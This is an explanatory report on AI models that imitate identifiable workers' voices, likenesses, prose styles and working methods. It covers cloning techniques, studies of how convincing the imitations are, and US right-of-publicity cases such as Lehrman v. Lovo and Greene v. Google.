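# Consent and Compensation When AI Models Imitate Specific Workers

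## What counts as imitating a specific worker?

An AI model imitates a specific worker when it produces speech, images, text or decisions that resemble those of one identifiable person, in a field where that person earns a living. This affects audiobook narrators, actors, novelists, illustrators and software engineers. Disputes tend to be about whether anyone asked or paid the worker. Both questions are hard to settle without knowing what the model copied, because different techniques and laws apply to a voice, a prose style, a famous name and a way of reviewing code.

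*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a "mimetic model" as an algorithm trained on one individual's data and designed to simulate what that individual would do in new situations. Chess engines that play like a particular opponent already met this definition. The paper distinguishes four roles: the target, whom the model simulates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who puts it to work; and the interactor, who deals with it. For an audiobook, these might be a narrator, a speech company, a publisher and a listener. The narrator's consent to the speech company does not by itself extend to the publisher.

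A model that imitates a worker can harm that worker even when everyone knows it is a model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine an online course that openly offers a model of each human teaching assistant, so that students can pick the one whose manner they like. The real assistants may still want a say and a fee, and an assistant's reputation may suffer if the model is rude to students.

### Voice, style, name and method

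The most familiar target is a person's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen performers and voice actors, calls a digitally made copy of either one a "digital replica" (*A.I. Digital Replicas*, 2024). The U.S. Copyright Office described the same thing as media that "realistically but falsely depict an individual" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2024). Two voice actors, for example, allege that a speech company sold clones of their voices, and Oetken (2025) allowed their suit to go forward in part in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*.

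Style is a looser case, because another writer can take up a novelist's pacing, vocabulary, mood and subject without copying a sentence. Readers of the romance novel *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found a note from an AI system left in its third chapter. According to 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels*, the note described a rewrite "to align more with J. Bree's style", a reference to another author, and listed changes including more tension and "gritty undertones". Those are qualities of a body of work, and nobody could point to a part of any single book as the thing taken.

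An AI product can use a worker's name and reputation without copying their work well. A customer pays for a famous critic's advice because of who the critic is, and generic advice under the critic's name may sell just as well. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* describes Expert Review, a since-withdrawn Grammarly tool that offered AI feedback "inspired" by well-known authors and academics, apparently without their permission.

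Working method is the know-how colleagues would miss if someone left, such as which faults an engineer looks for first, when she escalates an incident, and how she turns down a bad request. The open-source tool colleague.skill tries to put this know-how into files that an AI agent can load. Jiang reported that the tool had gone viral among uneasy young workers in China.

These categories overlap in practice. A voice clone sold under a narrator's own name uses both her voice and her reputation, and a chatbot that answers "as" a former manager may copy his phrasing as well as his judgement.

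### How people make the copies

A voice clone begins with a speech model that has not been tailored to the person. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a general model trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. After this training, the model could clone a speaker from a three-second recording in either of two ways. In one, a component called a speaker encoder converts the recording into a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and the model generates new speech to match. In the other, the user supplies the recording with its transcript, and the model treats the pair as an example to follow, which better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation. Engineers call both methods conditioning, meaning that the recording steers the output without changing the model's parameters.

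Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's parameters or adding new ones. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe a commercial Turkish speech system that offers both methods. Its "instant clone" conditions the model on 3 to 30 seconds of audio. Its "professional clone" needs one to five minutes of speech to train a small add-on for that voice, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*, up to a scaling factor. Training adjusts only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. The inner dimension of *BA* is 32 here, so for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which matches the model's width, the adapter holds about 65,000 numbers, compared with roughly a million in *W*. Training takes around two minutes on one graphics processor.

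Fine-tuning brings the clone closer to the real voice. In a test on four speakers, the average similarity between the clone and a fresh recording of the real person was 0.65 for instant clones and 0.77 for fine-tuned ones, on a scale where 1 means the software finds no difference. Saygili and colleagues work for the company that sells the service, and four speakers is a small sample, but the improvement is what one would expect.

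Productions have traditionally replicated a performer's face or body by scanning the performer with a camera rig and building a digital model from the images, but the scan is no longer necessary. The Association of Talent Agents notes in its *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) that producers can now build a replica from footage they shot for the film itself, and that the union's 2026 agreement still counts the result as a replica. An actor would almost certainly notice a scanning session, but making a replica from footage requires no session that would alert her to it.

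People can get a text or image model to imitate someone by prompting it or by fine-tuning it. Prompting means giving a finished model an instruction, such as "rewrite this in the style of J. Bree", perhaps with a few sample chapters. The model then relies on the samples and whatever it learned about the author during its original training, and its parameters do not change. To fine-tune a language model on an author, a developer has it predict each next word in her books and adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. Image models are fine-tuned in a similar way on one artist's captioned pictures. The resulting model or adapter is a file that people can copy, sell and share, which makes it more durable than a prompt.

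An agent built from a worker's files is mostly a case of prompting. The tool described in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects a person's chat logs, documents, emails and screenshots. A language model then extracts two sets of notes, one on how the person works and one on how the person communicates. The tool saves both as ordinary text files, which an agent reads when a task calls for them. A user who objects that "he would not say that" can add a correction, which the tool stores for next time. Zhou and colleagues claim that users can inspect, edit and delete the package of files, but not that the result reproduces the person faithfully or does the job well.

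### Replicas, invented performers and general models

Unlike a digital replica, a synthetic performer is not based on a specific person, or at least not one an audience could name. The 2026 union agreement, as summarised by the Association of Talent Agents, defines a "Synthetic" as an AI-generated asset in a role for which the producer has hired no human. It must give the clear impression of being a human performer, but it must not be recognisable as any identifiable performer or have a real person's voice.

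The same software can produce both cloned and invented voices. Alania-2 clones real speakers, but its two built-in voices came from written descriptions, and Saygili and colleagues say that they belong to nobody. They generated much of their training speech in a bank of 2,752 such voices, after discarding any that sounded too much like another in the bank. They did not use that filter to compare the invented voices with living speakers, so some could still resemble a working voice actor by chance.

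Both are built on the general model, which has learned from many people and resembles none of them in particular. The real speech in Alania-2's training set came from public YouTube videos and fell into nearly 20,000 clusters of speakers. Each of those speakers contributed something to how the system talks, but it would be a stretch to say the system imitates any one of them. Whether they should have been asked or paid is a fair question, but it is about using their recordings as material.

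A general model can start imitating a specific worker when someone directs it to. In the case of the novelist's leftover note, a single instruction was apparently enough. SAG-AFTRA negotiated terms for a similar borderline case in its 2023 film and television contract, where a producer prompts an image generator with a real performer's name and features and gets back what looks like an invented character. SAG-AFTRA tells its members that the producer needs the performer's consent if a principal facial feature (eyes, ears, nose or mouth) is recognisable as the performer's, even if the producer calls the character synthetic.

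### Three moments at which someone can ask

Consent can come up when a company collects training material, when someone makes a replica, and when someone uses that replica. A hypothetical example is Hester Lind, a narrator who has recorded forty audiobooks.

Suppose a distributor lets a technology company train speech models on its catalogue, including Lind's books. Something close to this happened at the audiobook distributor Findaway Voices. Its agreement with authors and publishers gave Apple a licence to use their audio files for machine learning. Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* (2023) reported that the clause appeared near the end of the document, under "Program Policies", and that users had found it in versions dating back to 2019. Findaway's separate agreement with narrators did not mention machine learning. Authors could opt out, but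 a narrator who did not own the recording could only ask the author to opt out. After SAG-AFTRA intervened, Findaway and Apple agreed to stop, although the clause was still in the agreement in May 2023.

Suppose Lind's distributor asks her directly, and she agrees to let her voice be one of thousands used to make a general model. That consent does not cover selling a Hester Lind voice.

That would take a second decision. ACX, the marketplace where publishers hire narrators for Amazon's Audible service, has offered this choice to a small group of American narrators in an invitation-only trial. Lind completes the steps that ACX's *Voice Replica Beta Help for Producers* lists for narrators who want a replica: reading supplied scripts for about two and a half hours, waiting up to several weeks, then reviewing and approving the result.

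If Lind had refused the training request, people could still have cloned her voice. A model that was not trained on her recordings can copy her voice from a few seconds of a free audiobook sample. Whether a stranger succeeds depends on the checks made before cloning, which vary even within one product. For a professional clone, Saygili and colleagues require the voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud, and software compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. For an instant clone, they accept the user's word that the speaker consents, and they acknowledge that this is a gap.

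Lind makes the third decision separately for each job. She may let her replica narrate a history of lighthouses and turn down a politician's memoir, since approving the replica commits her to neither. Narrators on ACX likewise choose title by title, and Audible promises in ACX's *Now in Beta* (2025) not to use a replica separately for any content without the narrator's approval. SAG-AFTRA describes a similar rule for film, under which a producer needs an actor's consent to scan her and new consent for each new project, or for a use different from the one she first approved.

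Consent to one use can also include consent to another. According to the ACX help page that rules out commercial use of a replica without consent, recordings may be used to develop the underlying technology. Lind set out to make a replica of herself and, perhaps without giving it much thought, also contributed training material. Actors have experienced cruder versions of this. In *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025), a study of voice actors, five participants had agreed to try out for a part but reported hearing their audition recordings in finished productions that had never hired them.

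The sequence fits voices and faces best. When a user prompts a chatbot for a passage in a living author's style, the user makes and uses the imitation in one step, so there is no replica for the author to approve beforehand. An office worker wrote her emails and review comments years earlier for other reasons, so the material has already been collected before anyone thinks of imitating her.

### What each body of law protects

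Copyright protects particular works, such as a novel or a recorded performance, against copying. The right of publicity, which in the United States is mostly state law, protects a person's control over commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. Contract law protects the promises parties make to one another.

Copyright is usually a poor fit for replicas, though people often turn to it first. Rothman (2024) pointed out in *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas* that the Office's report "isn't really about copyright", since it concerns voice and likeness. Lind's position is typical. If she narrated her forty books as work for hire, other people own the copyright in the recordings and can license them for training. Her right of publicity applies to a recognisable copy of her voice, so it matters mainly once someone makes and sells one. A contract could cover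 all three moments if she thought to ask for it, but it would bind only the companies that signed.

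## How closely can models imitate a named person, and does it cost that person work?

Many listeners would probably mistake a good clone of Hester Lind's voice for Lind herself. A model trained on a novelist's books can write short passages that readers prefer to a trained writer's imitation of the same novelist. There is much less evidence that such copies have cost particular people money, because these experiments recorded what people heard and preferred but did not track anyone's earnings.

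### Prose in a novelist's style

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared human and AI imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes $75 an excerpt. Each excerpt imitated one author's style in at most 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as the writers: twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the excerpt's content.

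Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better-written one. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's own version of the passage and picked the excerpt that better captured its style. The 28 writers acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online acted as general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

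For a second contest, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors from the list, using that author's complete works. Each model wrote one excerpt, which competed against the three human excerpts for that author. The table gives the odds ratios from both contests, where a figure above 1 favours the AI, followed by the approximate share of comparisons the AI excerpt won.

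| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios look more lopsided than the votes were because each ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds of winning. If the AI excerpt wins a share *p* of comparisons, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the human excerpt's odds are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the first by the second gives (*p*/(1 − *p*))². An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the AI excerpt about three times in four.

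The experts clearly preferred their fellow writers' imitations to those of the prompted models, but fine-tuning the models reversed that preference. On average, general readers already preferred the prompted models' prose to the human imitations, and thought the two about equally faithful to the author. But these readers hardly agreed with one another. When judging prompted text, they scored about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

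The fine-tuned result calls for caution. It rests on only 30 AI passages, so the figure for any one novelist is based on a single excerpt. The human passages were also all written by MFA writers imitating the novelists, so the result doesn't show whether readers would prefer the AI's version to, say, Atwood's own writing.

### Why fine-tuning made the difference

Prompted models tend to write in a recognisable house style, whoever they are asked to imitate. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Expert readers tended to reject the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, while general readers minded them much less.

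The training method helps explain how the house style disappeared. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the authors' e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's original passage. Each example paired a piece of plot with the sentences the author wrote for it, so the training task was very close to what the contest required. A prompt with twenty samples also gives the model the author's sentences, but it doesn't change the parameters that produce the house style.

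Clichés were one of those habits. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' preferences in the prompted excerpts, but about 1% after fine-tuning, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The three measured features of style together explained only a quarter of the original link, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

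The reversal largely holds when each author's results are compared across the two contests, so it does not seem to come from the second contest using only 30 of the original 50 authors. The AI's win rate for fidelity rose for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 34 percentage points. Its win rate for quality rose for 24, with a median gain of 13 points. Within the range tested, authors with more published text were no easier to imitate. The models also did not seem to win by copying, since the researchers kept the test passages out of the training data and the models' excerpts shared little wording with the authors' own versions.

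### Newer models, ordinary writers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well a later generation of models could imitate people who are not famous. They used only prompting, reasoning that an impersonator would probably choose the easiest method. They selected 100 reviewers from a collection of Amazon product reviews, choosing those whose style varied least from one review to the next. They tested Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. They gave each model three reviews by one person and had it write a new one about a different kind of product.

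Software judged the imitations by converting each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture the writer's style, and measuring the cosine distance between vectors. For two vectors *u* and *v*, this distance is 1 − (*u*·*v*)/(‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). Two genuine reviews were on average 0.20 apart if the same person wrote both and 0.37 apart if different people did. A cut-off of about 0.26 best separated same-writer pairs from different-writer pairs, so the researchers counted an imitation as successful if it was closer than that to the person's real reviews.

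GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek never succeeded in imitating the reviewers, while Grok succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude 2.5%. Gemini reached 32.5%, but largely by copying sentences from the reviewers' samples. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the reviewers' own. For comparison, checking one half of each reviewer's samples against the other half turned up 58 exact matches. The second prompt included an instruction not to copy, but Gemini's reviews still contained 690.

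This agrees with the experts' view of the prompted models in the earlier contest. Gupta and Ishihara did not test fine-tuning, so their study can neither confirm nor contradict the earlier result for it. Their software measure is also stricter than the general readers' judgments, since a prompted imitation can seem as good as a trained writer's attempt to a casual reader and still score far from the real author. Newer models have since replaced all of those in both studies, so neither gives a current figure for what prompting alone can do.

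For five of the six models, the more uniform a person's reviews were, the closer the imitation came. The distinctiveness of a reviewer's style made no reliable difference. It is unclear whether the same holds for novelists, but a long series written in one steady voice may be easy to imitate.

### How often people mistake a clone for the speaker

In listening tests, people often mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each. They played pairs of clips with different words to 304 listeners, who did not know that AI was involved, and asked whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener said yes for 83% of pairs.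 The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two different speakers with similar voices.

Clones appeared to do worse in a larger test. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected same-or-different judgements from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 American public figures and on clones made with another commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be the same person in only 59% of responses. But they gave that answer for only 69% of comparisons between two real recordings of one speaker, and for 26% of comparisons between different speakers. Listeners therefore matched a clone to its source about ten percentage points less often than they matched two real recordings of the same speaker.

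The two baselines probably differ because of how the real clips were recorded. Tang and Groh took theirs from interviews and podcasts, where the same person may sound quite different from one recording to the next. Barrington and colleagues used speakers who had recorded all their clips through a single web application, which likely made the clips easier to match. A figure such as "59% took the clone for the real speaker" is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how often listeners matched two genuine recordings of the same speaker.

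Most of these listeners did not know the voices well. In 78% of the *VIPBench* judgements, the listener could not correctly name the reference speaker from a short list. Regular listeners to Lind's audiobooks might do better. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voices of online content creators and played it to 65 people who followed one of them. People who commented on recognising the voice often added that something about it was off. This suggests that people who know a voice may notice flaws in a clone, but the sample was small and the cloning tool was free, so a better clone might have passed.

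Listeners also struggle to tell whether a voice is human. In a separate test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 people identified clones as AI 61% of the time and real voices as real 67% of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 people the same question about 40 real speakers and their clones. Participants judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths, background noise and obvious glitches from both sets, which a careful forger might also do.

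Narrating an audiobook is harder than imitating a voice in short clips, which averaged about five seconds in the Barrington study and twelve in *VIPBench*. An audiobook runs for hours, and the narrator has to keep characters distinct and pace scenes. A clone that passes for Lind over one sentence may still become tiresome after a few chapters.

### What users ask models to write

Good imitations matter more if many people want them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that users asked for fiction in 34% of 573,453 English-language conversations with two free chatbots built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the users had agreed to their release for research. The researchers used a language model to classify the conversations, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 300.

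A small group of enthusiasts accounts for much of that share. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. One person started nearly the same story about characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times. Because the chatbots were free and needed no account, their users may also have been unusual.

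About half of the fiction requests were for fanfiction, which borrows existing characters or settings, and just over a quarter were sexually explicit. Gupta and colleagues did not count how many requests named an author or asked for an author's style. Users who ask for a new scene with someone's characters may not care whether the sentences sound like the original writer. The most common sources were three video games and the manga series *Naruto*, so few of these users seem to have wanted a novelist's prose. The leftover note about J. Bree's style shows that at least one person preparing a novel for sale did ask for it, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many others do.

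Some readers want a particular writer's next instalment and will not wait for it. Gupta and colleagues describe a fanfiction author who had posted a chapter every two weeks for years, then learned that a devoted reader was putting each one into ChatGPT to get a version of the next. She wrote that "the AI feels so insulting and violating". ChatGPT's versions clearly stood in for a specific person's work between chapters, but they did not replace it, since the reader apparently kept waiting for the real chapters too.

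### Has anyone lost work to their own copy?

Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words at $81. Their MFA writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which someone would still have to steer and edit into a book. The price difference shows why a publisher might be tempted to use a model, but it does not measure any publisher's behaviour or any writer's loss.

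The experiment compared the $81 AI imitation with work by writers paid to sound like someone else. Ghostwriters and authors hired to continue a series do this for a living, and they may have more immediate cause for worry than the novelists they imitate. The novelists lose income only if readers buy the imitation in place of their books. Chakrabarty and colleagues think this is likely, and their argument bears on market harm in copyright law. But the readers in their experiment paid nothing and did not know which excerpts were AI. The researchers accept that labelling might weaken readers' preference for the AI excerpts, but reply that a low enough price could win buyers anyway. Both points are plausible, but a blind test cannot establish either.

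Some evidence comes from the book market, though it concerns AI writing in general. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, which linked language models to a large influx of self-published books. Many of these books have few ratings on Amazon, which suggests that individually they take few sales from anyone. Together, they could still make a new novelist harder to find, whether or not they imitated her.

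When a worker says that AI has taken her job, it can be unclear whether the AI imitated her or replaced her without imitating her. One way to tell is to ask whether she would have kept the work if nobody could have copied her in particular. Suppose a publisher stops hiring Hester Lind and uses an invented voice instead. She has lost the booking, but because the voice isn't a replica of hers, she has no replica to refuse or charge for.

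How often this happens will depend partly on how good invented voices are. When Lavan and colleagues played all three kinds of voice to a further 50 listeners in October 2024, the listeners labelled 39% of the invented voices human, compared with 70% of the clones and 72% of the real speakers. A producer who wanted a convincingly human voice at that time therefore had a reason to clone somebody, even if the audience would never recognise the person. If invented voices come to sound as human as clones, producers will have less reason to clone a narrator and the narrator will have less bargaining power, which requiring consent for clones would not prevent.

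The prose experiment shows the same division. General readers preferred the prompted models' writing even though they found it no closer to the author's style than the human version. Resemblance to the author therefore cannot explain the preference, and a model that imitated no one might compete just as well for those readers. Fine-tuning raised fidelity scores much more than quality scores. The added resemblance is worth most to buyers who want a particular writer, and among those buyers a copy could take sales that AI in general would not.

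The closest thing to a traceable loss comes from voice actors in the PRAC3 study who said they had heard their audition recordings in finished productions. If their accounts are right, each can point to a job that used their voice without paying them. But only five actors reported this, and the productions used real recordings, which a company could have misused in the same way before voice cloning existed.

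None of the imitation experiments tracked an author's sales or a narrator's bookings, and none tested pictures in an illustrator's style. To measure a loss caused by copying, researchers could track narrators' bookings before and after clones of them became available, and compare them with the bookings of similar narrators who had not been cloned. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether a drop in Lind's bookings came from her clone, cheap invented voices, or a bad year for audiobooks.

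## What rights do people have over their voice and likeness in the United States?

The right of publicity varies by state, and in many states a person does not need to be famous to rely on it. Courts first worked out how it applies to voices long before voice cloning, in disputes over advertisers who hired singers to sound like someone else.

### Why the law protects a voice

In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When her manager refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had a licence for the song, so it had not infringed the copyright. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Midler had a claim anyway. It held that a company commits a civil wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates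 a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

Copyright would not have helped Midler, because it covers works fixed in a lasting form, such as recordings, and a voice is not such a work. The Copyright Act also expressly allows people to make new recordings that imitate the sounds of old ones. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, but California was free to protect Midler's voice because voices fall outside copyright's subject matter.

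The court relied on judge-made law because California's publicity statute did not fit the facts. Section 3344 of the Civil Code forbids using another person's "voice" to advertise or sell goods without consent, but the voice in the commercial belonged to the backing singer. A voice clone is harder to classify because it may contain no sound that the person ever made, yet software computes it directly from recordings of that person.

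The Ninth Circuit upheld more than $2 million in damages for Tom Waits in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), after Frito-Lay used a soundalike in a radio commercial. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product, complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress.

The *Midler* rule best protects stars. Hester Lind has narrated forty audiobooks, but a court might not consider her voice widely known, and a publisher that uses a clone of her voice to read a novel is not obviously advertising anything. Two working voice actors in a similar position sued in New York, where the law is different.

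### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold voice recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. In July 2025 Oetken, the federal judge in their case, decided which of their claims could go forward, and at that stage he had to assume that their account was true. They say that an anonymous customer paid Sage $400 in 2019 to record what he called test scripts for radio ads, which would "only be consumed internally". In 2020 another customer hired Lehrman to record scripts for "research purposes only". At Lehrman's request, the customer guaranteed that he would use them for nothing else, and paid him $1,200. Both customers turned out to represent Lovo, a company that sold computer-generated narration by subscription.

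In the summer of 2023, the two actors heard a podcast with a synthetic narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of hers as "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow was apparently the software's default voice. Lovo told the actors' lawyers that it had permission, that neither voice was popular and that it had removed both. The actors dispute the last claim.

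The Fiverr messages gave the actors a contract claim. Lovo argued that New York law requires a signed document for an open-ended promise like this one, and that the messages did not identify the parties. Oetken held that messages setting out the recordings, the price and the limits on use could be enough, and that a screen name can count as a signature. Fiverr's terms did not help Lovo much either, because buyers of voice recordings got only "basic rights" and had to pay extra for the right to promote a product. Lovo conceded it had not bought that right.

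The claim that matters most to other performers came under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that these sections exclude digital replicas of living people because New York passed a separate provision in 2021 on replicas of the dead. He reasoned that the legislature had no need to mention living people again, because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under the older sections. He also held that Lovo could not avoid liability by giving the clones invented names, since the actors had plausibly alleged that people could recognise them.

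A person normally has one year from first publication to sue under these sections, and Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the lawsuit. Oetken let the claim continue because a new publication can restart that period. Unlike a photograph, a clone keeps producing new recordings after it is published.

The amount the actors could recover under this claim is less clear. The legal commentary *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (ROP is the right of publicity) notes that New York's right is narrower than other states' and expresses doubt that selling the clone itself counts as a use for "trade". On that view, the actors could recover for Lovo's advertisements but perhaps not for the narration its customers generated. Since that narration is what would replace an actor's paid work, most of the damages could depend on whether the right covers it.

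Oetken also allowed claims under New York's consumer protection laws. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in whatever they generated. If New York law forbids commercial use of the clones without the actors' consent, subscribers received less than they paid for and could face claims themselves. The actors could sue over this promise because they competed with Lovo, which they say drew customers away by presenting the clones as legal to use, and lost work counts directly as an injury for these claims.

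Their trademark claims failed. A trademark identifies who made a product, and Oetken reasoned that a voice actor's voice is mostly the product itself. He compared the case to an earlier one about a calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. Everyone could recognise Ruth, but the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had published it. Oetken was also concerned that Lehrman could have used a trademark in his voice to sue a younger actor who happened to sound like him, because trademark owners do not have to prove intent. People can also sign trademark rights away. Jacques Cousteau assigned his to the Cousteau Society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business.

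Most of the copyright claims also failed. Even a close vocal clone did not infringe, because copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, not new sounds that imitate them. Sage kept one claim, over Lovo's use of part of her recording in a presentation to investors. The actors also argued that Lovo had infringed their copyright by training its software on their recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because they had not explained in their complaint what training involves, but he allowed them to try again.

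The fraud claim failed partly because of how New York calculates damages. A victim of fraud can recover what she lost out of pocket, but not what she might have earned if nobody had deceived her. Lovo had paid both actors the agreed fees, so they had not shown an out-of-pocket loss, even if they would have charged far more for a clone.

### When the company runs out of money

According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets and divides the proceeds among its creditors. The suit had not reached trial when Oetken paused it on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion by Lovo to dismiss it.

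Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, but the liabilities can hardly include a realistic sum for the suit the actors had brought on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission. Lovo had advertised that it created its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 of those speakers proved their claims, the money left after the listed debts would come to about $227 each before the trustee's costs, which is less than Sage's original fee of $400.

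The actors may still be able to claim a share from the trustee. Anyone who buys Lovo's software and resumes selling the clones would need their consent, as Lovo did. The actors could in principle sue Lovo's customers, who Oetken thought might also be liable, but they would have to find and sue each one for what might be a small sum. For a performer dealing with a start-up, payment in advance may be worth more than even a legally enforceable promise of royalties.

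### Greene v. Google

The suit against Google is mainly about whether it copied anyone's voice, since Google could easily pay a judgment. David Greene hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a former colleague emailed him in the fall of 2024 to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. The colleague was asking about NotebookLM, a tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast with a male and a female host.

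Greene's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a California state court that January, alleges that the male host has his "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms" and that Google intended this. He cites a forensic company's comparison of the two voices and listeners who noticed the resemblance. He also says he lost licensing opportunities. As evidence that companies pay for such licences, he points to Speechify, a text-to-speech company that signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow and Snoop Dogg before making AI versions of their voices.

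Google called the allegations "baseless" and said it had based the voice on a paid professional actor, according to Newser's *Radio Host Alleges Google's AI Podcast Voice Mimics Him*. Paying the actor would not be a complete defence, since Ford's agency had paid its singer too. Much would depend on whether Google chose or directed the actor to sound like Greene. If the actor spoke in his own voice, a ruling for Greene could make it hard for the actor to sell his work, a problem similar to the one Oetken saw for newcomers.

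The source of the voice may also affect which of Greene's claims can succeed. He is suing under both section 3344 and the judge-made right of publicity. *Midler* suggests that if the voice is another man's, the statute does not apply, but the judge-made rule against deliberate imitation still might.

Google first tried to move the case to federal court. It argued that Greene was really objecting to the copying of his broadcasts, which would make his suit a copyright case. In July, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument and sent the case back to state court (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). Breyer distinguished between the inputs to Google's model and its outputs. Greene alleged that Google had trained the model on his recordings, but only to explain how it had obtained the voice. He was suing over the use of a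 voice like his in the finished product.

Breyer contrasted this with two earlier cases in which copyright law had overridden state claims. In one, a singer objected to the use of a sample from her song, and in the other, an actor objected to the distribution of his performance in a film. Both complaints were about the use of a particular recorded performance, while Greene's was about a voice, which no recording can fully contain. Google also argued that *Midler* was different because a human had done the imitating. Breyer replied that the ruling in *Midler* was about imitating a voice, whoever or whatever does it.

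This distinction helps Greene, but it also limits what performers can claim. Breyer noted that copyright law would override Greene's unfair competition claim if Greene meant that the copying itself was unfair. An objection to copying Lind's recordings for training would therefore generally belong to whoever owns the recordings.

The remand order decided only which court should hear the case, under a rule that resolves doubts in favour of the state court. It did not decide whether Google had imitated Greene or whether he had described a valid claim. Google then filed a demurrer, an argument that a plaintiff has no valid claim even if all his allegations are true. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported on 29 October that a California judge had overruled the demurrer. Greene can now pursue his claims but still has to prove them.

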